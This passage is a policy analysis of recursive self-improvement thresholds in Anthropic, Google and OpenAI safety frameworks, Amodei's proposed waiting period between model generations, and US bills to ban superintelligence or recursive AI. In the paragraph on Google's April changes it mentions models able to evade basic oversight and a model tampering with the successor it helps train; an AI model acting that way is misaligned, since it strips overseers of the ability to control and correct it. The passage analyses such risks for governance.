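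Anthropic then revised its definition twice. In April, it clarified that the doubling referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise have been, but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other constraints, since that balance might continue. Anthropic describes the threshold as an attempt to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

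On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

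The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects. This is sensible, since waiting to observe a doubling means learning of it only after it has happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the duty to get an outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

Google's main change in April was to add "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One level covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Google now treats this risk together with AI research. This makes sense for self-improvement, because a model that helps train its successor could tamper with it.

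OpenAI published an additional document in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### A system that is good only at AI research

Suppose a company builds an AI that does every part of AI research exactly as well as the company's staff, at three times the cost, but is poor at law, medicine, sales and most other work.

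This system would meet Anthropic's threshold immediately, because it could replace the research staff at a cost within the limit, and its failings at other work don't matter. Under Google's rules, it would be capable enough for the automation level but probably too expensive to qualify. It might still reach the acceleration level after Google had used it for a while.

Under OpenAI's rules, the system would be well past the High level but not at Critical on its first day. OpenAI describes Critical as fully automated AI research, which this system can do, but defines it as either superhuman ability or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months." By the parity argument, many copies of a researcher no better than its creators might reach that pace. If they did, and "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before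 the system met the definition.

These differences come from wording that the companies could easily change. A rule based on general ability would have a deeper problem, because it might never apply to this system, only to something it had built.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that doesn't depend on how an AI compares with people. His five elements for a law on leading AI companies include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Parekh's summary (2026, *AI*), a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

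Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

This threshold compares each new model with the one before it. A regulator would not have to know whether an intelligence explosion starts below, at or above the human level, because the wait would apply to every large step. It would only have to decide what counts as "significantly more capable", but that is difficult because a model can improve a lot at mathematics and hardly at all at judging research.

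The wait slows improvement by lengthening the generation time. In the earlier example of three-month rounds that each add 30%, capability multiplies by almost 2.9 a year. Adding 14 days to each round reduces this to about 2.5, and adding 60 to 90 days reduces it to between 1.7 and 1.9. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. A wait that begins when a company trains a new model might also not delay improvements to an existing model's scaffold.

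Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the wait is far too short. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI will need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and even the waits that Amodei wants in law would add only 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop instead of slowing down.

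Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Besides the wait, his proposal would let government or licensed testers block a model's training as well as its release, so the law could stop a particular model even if developers kept racing to build others.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, Roll Call reported in September in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Individuals who broke the ban could face up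 to 20 years in prison.

Despite the name, this threshold is closer to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI than to what they call superintelligence. It is also a threshold for general ability, so it might not cover a system that is good only at AI research. Prosecutors could argue that such a system is easy to modify because it can modify itself, but a court might disagree.

A ban on self-improvement itself would avoid this problem. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar had called banning AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna has a separate plan for a temporary ban on "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

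*Reason* objected in a headline that the broader bill would criminalise today's AI, and a ban on AI that builds better AI could do the same. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for building the next Claude. A ban on any such help would forbid the way leading companies now work, but if the ban covered only AI that works without people, a company could keep a few staff to approve the AI's decisions and continue at almost the same speed.

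Legislators would therefore have to say how much of the work an AI may do. On Epoch AI's scale, a ban on research done without human involvement would have affected none of the work Anthropic measured in August, while a ban on research that AI leads under human supervision would have affected about a quarter of it.
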